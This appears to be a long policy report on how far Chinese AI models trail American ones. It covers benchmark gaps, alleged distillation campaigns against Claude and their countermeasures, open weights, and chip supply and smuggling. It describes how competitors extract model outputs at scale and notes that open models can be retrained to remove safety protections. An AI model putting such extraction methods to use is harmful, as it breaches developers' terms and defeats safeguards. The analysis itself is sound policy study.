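CAISI's results for V4 have the same pattern. V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three maths benchmarks, where both models scored above 90%. It was 14 to 17 percentage points behind on abstract reasoning puzzles, hacking challenges and rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI had kept the software test entirely private, and outsiders had seen little of the puzzles. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them because V4 did badly on them.

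American companies also tune their models to benchmarks, so tuning distorts the measured gap only if followers do it more. They have some reason to, because a high headline score helps a company more when it is trying to prove it has caught up. Private tests can overstate the gap, because evaluators often run open models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and technical faults there can lower the scores. These faults probably explain some of the difference between public and private tests, but they seem unlikely to explain why the gap is almost twice as long on private ones.

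### Points are not months

A gap in points is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the leading models' scores are rising. In late April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60, again an 8-point gap but on a different scale from Epoch AI's. Using a slightly later version of the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb put V4 only 2.2 months behind, because a closed model had first reached V4's score in February.

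Small score gaps can therefore be misleading. Stanford put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026. That could represent many months of work if all the models already score near the maximum on the benchmark, or a few weeks if scores are rising quickly.

### The gap in hacking skills

The lead in general ability may also differ from the lead in the abilities that worry governments most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. It matched models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but was nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so China seemed to be catching up.

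But those comparisons were with closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with the newer American models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models ran their own code on the target in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none.

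K3 clearly hadn't matched the jump three months later, though this doesn't give the delay in months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, 6 to 7 months behind on a separate index of hacking skills. So the lead in hacking ability was probably longer than the lead in general ability, and it is less clear that the hacking lead was still shrinking.

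### Models that nobody outside can test

Every figure so far treats the best publicly available models as the frontier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it six weeks later for a small group of partners, and released the roughly comparable Claude Fable 5 to everybody on 9 June. Counting from public release therefore dates this level of ability three and a half months after Anthropic's staff had access to it.

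Chinese companies also test models internally before release, so the American lead is understated only if American companies wait longer to release theirs. scaling01 thinks American companies' heavier safety testing could add about a month. Such delays aren't new, as Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Unreleased models have probably made the lead look too short in most years, which wouldn't by itself make the lead appear to shrink.

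If developers withhold finished models during a slowdown, their lead in released models shrinks, but their actual lead may not. scaling01 suspects that this explains part of K3's apparent success, since OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be holding back their most capable models at the time. Observers who looked only at released models could conclude that China was exploiting a slowdown even if it was only continuing as before.

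The gap can also be measured forward, as the time the follower will need to match the leader's current ability, rather than backward, as the time since the leader reached the follower's current ability. The forward gap is a forecast, and it matters more to anyone considering stopping now. In July, scaling01 extended the trend lines on Epoch AI's index and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a likely range of about 9 to 14 months. K3's backward gap on the same index was about five months.

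That forecast may have been too slow. By early November, about seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index. This is a different index, and Fable 5 is only a stand-in for Mythos, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But anyone planning a long pause on the assumption that China needs a year to catch up has reason to worry.

### Has the gap narrowed since R1?

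Raschka's figures, which use one scale throughout, make the strongest case that the gap has narrowed. R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Cloutier and colleagues go further and argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents.

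The halving depends a lot on which model starts the era. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. If the era started with GPT-5.2, open models would still be catching up faster than before, but not twice as fast. Cloutier and colleagues also say that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis' own staff prefer Fable for daily work.

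Epoch AI's scores suggest instead that K3 was further behind than R1. R1 was 1.1 to 4.3 months behind and K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, depending on whether one counts from the first American model that scored above each or the last one that scored below it. On both private and public benchmarks, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and then grew until at least spring 2026.

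DeepSeek's R1 is an awkward baseline for later models because it came at one of the times when followers were closest to the leader. OpenAI had just found a new way to improve models, and DeepSeek reproduced it within months. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles like this, in which a leader jumps ahead and others then work out how it was done.

If the comparison starts in late 2025 instead, the sources mostly agree that the gap has narrowed. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese models were almost seven months behind in November 2025, five in April 2026 and 4.4 in July. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model 5 points behind on that index on 1 September, down from an average of 8 earlier in the year. At 14 points a year, that is a little over four months. K3.1 Pro's 64-day gap in November is consistent with this narrowing, though it comes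 from another index.

The gap in general ability has very probably narrowed since late 2025. It is about as likely as not to be narrower than when R1 came out, because the two indexes with the best coverage give conflicting results. A sensible estimate for the public lead at the end of 2026 is three to five months. The lead on unfamiliar tasks or in hacking could easily be several months longer, but the private-test figures of 8 to 10 months predate K3, and K3.1 Pro may have reduced them.

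## How followers copy the leader: distillation, open weights and published methods

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier on much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers keep up partly by training on the outputs of stronger models, building on open ones and reimplementing ideas that others have already made to work. If they rely on this heavily enough, they will slow down when the leader does, whether or not they want to.

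### What a student model learns from

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger model, the teacher. In the simplest form, the developer collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones, and trains the student to reproduce the rest one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token the teacher wrote, the training software calculates a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to that token. The loss is about 1.6 if p is 0.2 and about 0.1 if p is 0.9. The software then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. After enough examples, the student answers much as the teacher would, even on new questions.

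Epoch AI points out that distillation, strictly speaking, means training a student model on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the single token the teacher chose, but a competitor using someone else's model normally sees only the text.

Developers can also collect reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. A trace is more useful than the answer alone because the student model can learn how to reach the answer. Many American developers hide their models' traces for this reason, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

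A student can also learn from the teacher's judgements. It attempts a hard task several times, the teacher grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This takes a strong teacher only when the work is hard to check. CNAS gives the example of converting a whole codebase to another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge whether every feature still works. Because the student is practising rather than imitating, it could in principle become better at the task than its teacher, as long as the teacher can recognise good work that it couldn't have produced itself.

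### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In the best-documented example, DeepSeek copied its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team generated 800,000 examples with R1 and trained six smaller open models on them. The team gave these smaller models no reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), so the models' scores come from imitation alone. The table gives percentage scores on a school maths competition (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

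| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| No teacher, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
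| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at competition maths, but it was worse than both at science and programming. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing gets 25%. The habit of working through a problem and checking each step seems to transfer easily, but knowledge transfers less well, probably because a small model has less room for it.

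For a follower, the most important comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek trained one for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. The other, which learned by imitating R1, scored 72.6% and needed far less computing. But no student matched R1 on any of these tests, and Guo and colleagues think that pushing the limits of AI may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

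A rival would probably gain less than this from distilling an American model, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on. Distillation also doesn't remove the cost of pretraining, since the students were already capable models before it began. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek pretrained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion.

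### The accusations against Chinese companies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, days after R1 came out, but did not say how much of their output DeepSeek had used. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues reply that DeepSeek trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from OpenAI indirectly, but they deny deliberately including such answers in the last phase of pretraining.

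DeepSeek also tested whether a model can learn to reason without copying one that already does. It started with a Qwen maths model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so the model can't have learned from o1's outputs. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary version. The result makes it plausible that R1 learned to reason mostly by trial and error, though it doesn't rule out some help from OpenAI's models.

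Anthropic was much more specific in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and alleged over 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. CNAS quotes an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The token figures below divide that total in proportion to the number of exchanges.

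| Company | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1–4 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 30–85 billion | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120–325 billion | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

A third of the total would be roughly 8 to 20 times the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek used to train R1, although CNAS argues that it would be orders of magnitude more. The companies also didn't take equal shares, and DeepSeek's would have been smaller than R1's set of examples. Volume is a poor guide to what a company gained. MiniMax allegedly took almost four times as much as Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the best Chinese model that April on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's small share included grading,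 and a few well-chosen judgements might be more useful than many ordinary answers.

Outsiders can't check these figures because the evidence is mostly Anthropic's own records of who sent what. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it has long supported export controls on chips and argues in the same post that distillation makes them more necessary. But other sources support the general claim. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single attempt to extract reasoning, though it didn't say who was responsible. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, saying that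 Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts.

People who agree that a developer distilled a rival's model can still disagree about whether it was wrong. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a common and legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors distilling its models without permission. Whether such copying is wrong matters for law and policy, but it doesn't change how much distillation speeds up a follower.

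### How much is the copying worth?

Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, had already told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that Chinese companies use distillation to stay close and to make up for scarce chips. The ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accused the company of ignoring evidence against its wider position.

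Epoch AI gives a more useful estimate because it tries to express the gains from distillation as a saving in compute. The saving can be enormous on single benchmarks. The models distilled from R1, for example, performed on maths like models with many times more pretraining. The evidence is weaker for a broad range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 outscored the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. People preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the smaller model does worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves a follower several times its compute, which is a lot but less than the tenfold gap in compute between follower and leader. If the saving were fourfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform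 as if it had two-fifths.

Lambert is more doubtful about how much distillation matters. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert wrote that it probably explained a large part of how open models keep up, but expected it to become less relevant as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. A model that learns mostly from its own attempts needs practice environments and compute, and a teacher model's answers can't fully replace those. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert called distillation "not a panacea" and predicted that restrictions on it would not determine who is ahead.

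Nobody can directly measure how much distillation helps Chinese models. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. They have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models are closer to American ones at science and coding than at abstract puzzles, but this could be because Chinese companies copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because they put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for.

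CNAS argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for these companies to distil so much if it didn't help them. That seems right, but it is weak evidence that they depend on distillation. Buying answers costs little compared with a large training run, so it could be well worth doing even if it only brought the next model forward by a few weeks. CNAS also notes that China has few firms selling expert-written data and practice environments of the kind American developers buy. This is better evidence that Chinese companies rely on American models. It also suggests that if they lost access to those models, they would build or pay for such firms at home. The loss would then probably delay them by months but not halt their progress.

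### Countermeasures, and whether the lag grew

American developers defend against distillation by hiding reasoning traces, looking for suspicious patterns of use and sharing warning signs with each other. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on customers and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary users. In September 2025 it barred companies with majority owners in China, wherever they operate. The White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation in April 2026, and a House committee unanimously passed a bill that would lead to sanctions.

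Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, warned the Senate in the same month that some defences could backfire by making American products less competitive or diverting resources from work on bigger threats. Companies can also lose secrets to hackers and disloyal employees, and stopping distillation would not prevent either.

By early November, there was no sign that the countermeasures had made Chinese models fall further behind. If anything, the gap had narrowed during the year. Later forecasts were more pessimistic. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing both chip shortages and the crackdown on distillation. The effects of the two are hard to separate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)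 reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all access to overseas computing.

It may also be too early to see the effects of a crackdown. Companies release a model several months after collecting the data for it, so a crackdown that began to work in the autumn would mostly affect releases in 2027. RogerDearnaley, who suspected that Chinese companies had already begun to fall behind, could therefore be right that a crackdown would slow them but too early in thinking that it already had.

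### Open weights and published methods

Followers can also learn from what other developers give away. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published the weights, the six distilled models and a detailed account of the training. The central method, GRPO, is simple enough to explain with one example. The model answers the same question 16 times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then scores each answer against the group:

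advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. No human has to write out the reasoning, and DeepSeek doesn't need the second large model that an older method used to estimate how good each answer is.

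The paper also describes methods DeepSeek tried that did not work well: rewarding individual steps of reasoning, searching through possible answers as game-playing programs do, and running reinforcement learning on smaller models. A competitor who reads this could avoid spending months on the same methods.

Open R1, a public project to reproduce R1, dates from the month of R1's release, according to the references in *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025). Another group released two million reasoning traces generated with R1, a dataset that *MiroMind-M1* (2025) cites. By May, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had surveyed the reproduction attempts. One team used reinforcement learning alone to get a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME. Other teams further trained DeepSeek's distilled models. One raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 28.9% to 43.1%, and another raised the 7-billion-parameter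 model from 55.5% to 69.8%, level with DeepSeek's distilled model of twice the size.

None of these small models matched R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The method spread within weeks, but only a few companies had a base model and enough compute to use it at full scale.

Moonshot released even more with Kimi K3. It published the weights and a 47-page technical report. It also released the code for its new attention mechanism, for spreading the model across many chips and for the practice environments it used in reinforcement learning, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes. Diogenes / Oratis point out in *Kimi K3* that each of the main design ideas works separately, so another developer can use one without adopting the whole model.

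A developer can stop selling access to a closed model in an afternoon, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safety protections, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge about R1. Other developers can distil an open model too. CNAS notes that once one Chinese company has absorbed capabilities from an American model, other Chinese companies can freely distil that company's model. If access to Claude were cut off today, whatever capabilities K3 gained from earlier versions of Claude would still be available to everybody.

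Even without a paper or weights, followers gain a lot from knowing that something is possible. OpenAI published little about how o1 worked, yet several developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first one did. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's version scored 80.3% on one measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%.

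### Why Chinese companies publish

One reason to publish a model's weights is being behind, since a company that can't offer the best model can offer one that customers are free to run and change. Lambert argues that Chinese companies need people to believe they are keeping up, because this brings in investors and users, and a strong open model is a public demonstration that they are. Publishing the weights may also help a company that is short of chips, because other companies can then serve the model on their own. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it didn't have enough chips to serve them, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

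Chinese companies also benefit from each other's openness. Lambert says they deliberately build on their rivals' published work, while American researchers trade secrets informally with friends after work. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after the success of DeepSeek's R1 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

These reasons would mostly weaken if a Chinese company took the lead. It could then charge for access to the best model, and publishing the weights would give that advantage to its rivals. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing weaker ones openly, and it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights. Mark Zuckerberg called open AI the path forward in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly also planning to keep its next models closed, at least at first.

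Moonshot is a partial exception. It published K3's weights ten days after the model topped a leaderboard for web programming. But K3 was still months behind in general ability, so Moonshot hasn't yet had to decide whether to publish the weights of a model that leads overall. It seems more likely than not that a Chinese company with a clear overall lead would keep its best model's weights private, unless Beijing wanted them published.

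American developers can also copy Chinese ones, which matters to any developer considering a pause. Epoch AI notes that the large American companies read the research literature and can copy open models as easily as anyone. An American developer that paused for six months could quickly recover some lost ground by using whatever Chinese companies had published in the meantime. It would be unwise to count on this after a Chinese company had moved ahead.

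### Can followers overtake?

Followers can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, which might suggest that they can't pass the leader. *America First*, a newsletter post from summer 2026, applies this idea to whether the United States could set the pace of AI progress on its own. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might slow progress worldwide without a treaty. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, based on little besides "a few interesting tweets".

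Lambert finds it surprising that closed models haven't pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute their developers have. This is somewhat better evidence for dependence, since a steady gap makes sense if followers' progress comes largely from the leader. But Epoch AI suggests that the gap in compute may not have changed much either. If so, followers could have kept pace without learning anything from the leader.

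There is also good evidence that followers can do more than copy. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be strange if they could take finished methods from elsewhere. DeepSeek invented GRPO, and *America First* acknowledges that American companies have adopted several Chinese techniques. K3 beat every closed model on that web programming leaderboard within hours of its launch. It could hardly have done so by imitation alone, though it could have combined what it learned from several teacher models with practice of its own.

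So followers can pass the leader in particular skills. They haven't yet done so in general ability, and Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute could. To get ahead, followers need their own discoveries, because distillation and borrowed ideas only help them catch up. Most of the big discoveries so far, including the Transformer (the design behind almost all current language models) and reasoning models, have come from companies with plenty of compute, which can test more ideas and pay more for researchers.

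That argument assumes the leader keeps improving, though. A follower has to make discoveries faster than a quickly improving leader to overtake it, but once the leader stops, even slow progress is enough. A Chinese company could use copying to reach the level of the last American release at close to its usual speed, and would then continue more slowly on its own. Followers' dependence on copying therefore makes a leader's pause safer for longer, but it can't make an indefinite pause safe.

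### What different slowdowns take away from followers

When a leader delays its next training run, its followers lose very little at first. During Anthropic's delay, Chinese companies can keep distilling the Claude models already on sale, to whatever extent Anthropic's defences allow. The delay only postpones their chance to distil the next model.

Withholding a finished model deprives followers of more. Hacking may be an example, since Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners and K3 was further behind in hacking than in general ability. This is weak evidence that withholding works, because K3 might have been weak at hacking for other reasons, such as Moonshot having less hacking practice material, and because the similar Claude Fable 5 had been on general sale for several weeks when K3 came out.

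Followers lose much less if only one company withholds its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. It could presumably switch to OpenAI or Google just as quickly if their models became the best available. Followers would therefore run short of new material only if all the American companies held back, and even then weaker developers could still learn from the models already on sale and from open ones such as K3.

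A withheld model also becomes more tempting to steal. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives better protection of the weights as one of the two main reasons for Anthropic's delay. If that work succeeds, the delay will make it more effective to withhold a model later. Without such protection, a rival could steal a company's withheld model and gain more than it would have learned from buying access.

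## Whether China could speed up: chips, money and people

A rival can speed up during someone else's pause only if it has spare resources, such as idle chips, unspent money or researchers it could move from other work. Chinese developers have plenty of electricity but few advanced chips, so their ability to speed up depends mostly on whether they could get more chips, or use the ones they have differently, before the pause ended.

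### How much compute each country has

Researchers count different kinds of AI chip in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip first shipped in 2022, and a chip that performs twice as many operations per second counts as two. On this measure, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 22 million worldwide.

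China's largest AI data centres are also smaller than the largest in the United States. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

China's quickest way to speed up might therefore be to pool the chips it already has. Together they would come to nearly three times what xAI had at the end of 2025, though companies would have to take many of them from paying customers. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States would keep its compute lead even if China centralised almost all its chips by 2027. That is probably right, but a compute lead doesn't protect a developer that has stopped training, so pooling would be most useful to China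 during an American pause.

### Huawei and the memory shortage

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million).

China is limited partly by chip manufacturing, because American export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of the country. As a result, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects this disadvantage to last until at least 2030.

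Memory is the tighter limit for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it running. Huawei is stretching its HBM supply a long way, judging by Epoch AI's best guess at the company's 2026 output.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
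| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of that memory in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Other Chinese designers add less than their targets suggest. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it competes with Huawei for SMIC's production capacity and needs large amounts of HBM.

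A short pause would also end before China could produce more chips in response. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips. If Beijing ordered more production on the day an American company began a six-week pause, the first extra chips would arrive about eight months later, long after the pause had ended.

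### Buying and smuggling Nvidia chips

Washington bans the sale of Nvidia's newest chips to China, but in January 2026 it began to consider licences for the older H200. The conditions included capping shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users (Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026)). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Epoch AI's smuggling cases imply a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, about a ninth of Huawei's 2026 output in H100-equivalents.

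China could have imported more Nvidia H200 chips than it did. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had been refusing most H200 deliveries, which the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise attributes to a wish to build demand for Chinese chips. Chinese companies still wanted the H200, and Tom's Hardware reports that some considered the black market when the chips were stuck at the border. This is good evidence that China was not going as fast as it could, because a government that cared only about catching up would have let the chips in. Beijing could still change its mind, but it would now also need Nvidia to resume shipments.

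Smuggling has supplied far more. Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much compute was smuggled into China through 2025. The first started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers allegedly diverted, according to indictments and news reports, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the volume each one handled. The methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

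Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smugglers can respond quickly. Epoch AI's estimates of chips smuggled into China rise from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because Washington restricted another Nvidia chip in April 2025, which made smuggling more profitable. But American prosecutors have since broken up some of the largest alleged operations, including one accused of diverting $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers.

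### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. Tom's Hardware describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented 2,300 banned Nvidia chips in Jakarta from an Indonesian company, an arrangement lawyers considered completely legal. The total amount of compute that Chinese companies rent is almost unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. The lower bound is about a third of the compute inside China, and the upper bound is nearly five times that compute.

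Renting is the only source of extra compute that might work within weeks, because the chips are already installed. The US government moved to block this option in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

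Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so many Chinese customers may keep their access until mid-February 2027. After that, the rule's effect will depend on how well data centres check who their customers are. If the rule works, Chinese companies will lose their fastest way to exploit a pause and some of the compute they use now.

### What Chinese developers say, and how far efficiency goes

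The heads of Chinese laboratories have mostly said that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on advanced chips were. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in Beijing that meeting customers' demands used up most of the team's resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research. Executives have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, since it gives them an excuse for being behind. But Moonshot turned away new subscribers after Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, which it probably would not have done if it had chips to spare.

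Better methods can make up for some of the missing chips. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the arithmetic to about an eighteenth of what using them all would take. Huawei conserves scarce HBM by using slower memory in the 950PR, a chip designed for reading a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic. It reserves HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to writing the answer because that requires repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory.

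As a rough calculation, suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level through efficiency alone, since 3 to the power of 2.1 is about 10. If distillation also cut the compute it needed to a quarter, efficiency would have to make up only the remaining factor of 2.5, which would take about ten months.

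More efficient methods don't close the gap while the leader keeps advancing, because the leader can apply the same methods to ten times as many chips. If the leader paused, Chinese developers could catch up without speeding up. Efficiency would reduce the number of chips they need to test new methods and serve customers, but they would still need some.

### Money and people

Stanford's 2026 figures put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This exaggerates the difference because the figures leave out Chinese state funds. They also leave out what large companies in both countries spend from their own revenue.

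Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* finds that since 2022 technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States and roughly $67 billion in China, or 13 to 1. The Chinese figure may be too low, because state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms are also building data centres. The ratio of US to Chinese compute is about 7 to 1.

Beijing could presumably find more money during an American pause, but the supply of chips it could buy is limited. Smuggled chips already sell for up to twice the normal price, so part of a larger budget would go on outbidding other Chinese buyers. Extra money would be far more useful if Washington allowed chip sales to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that a training cluster built from the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would cost only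 about 20% more than one built from the best American chips, a difference that state subsidies could easily cover.

China is also unlikely to speed up much by putting more people on AI research. TIME credits America's position partly to its larger share of top talent, and nobody can train senior researchers in a few months. Chinese companies could move engineers from products to research, but they would need chips for their experiments.

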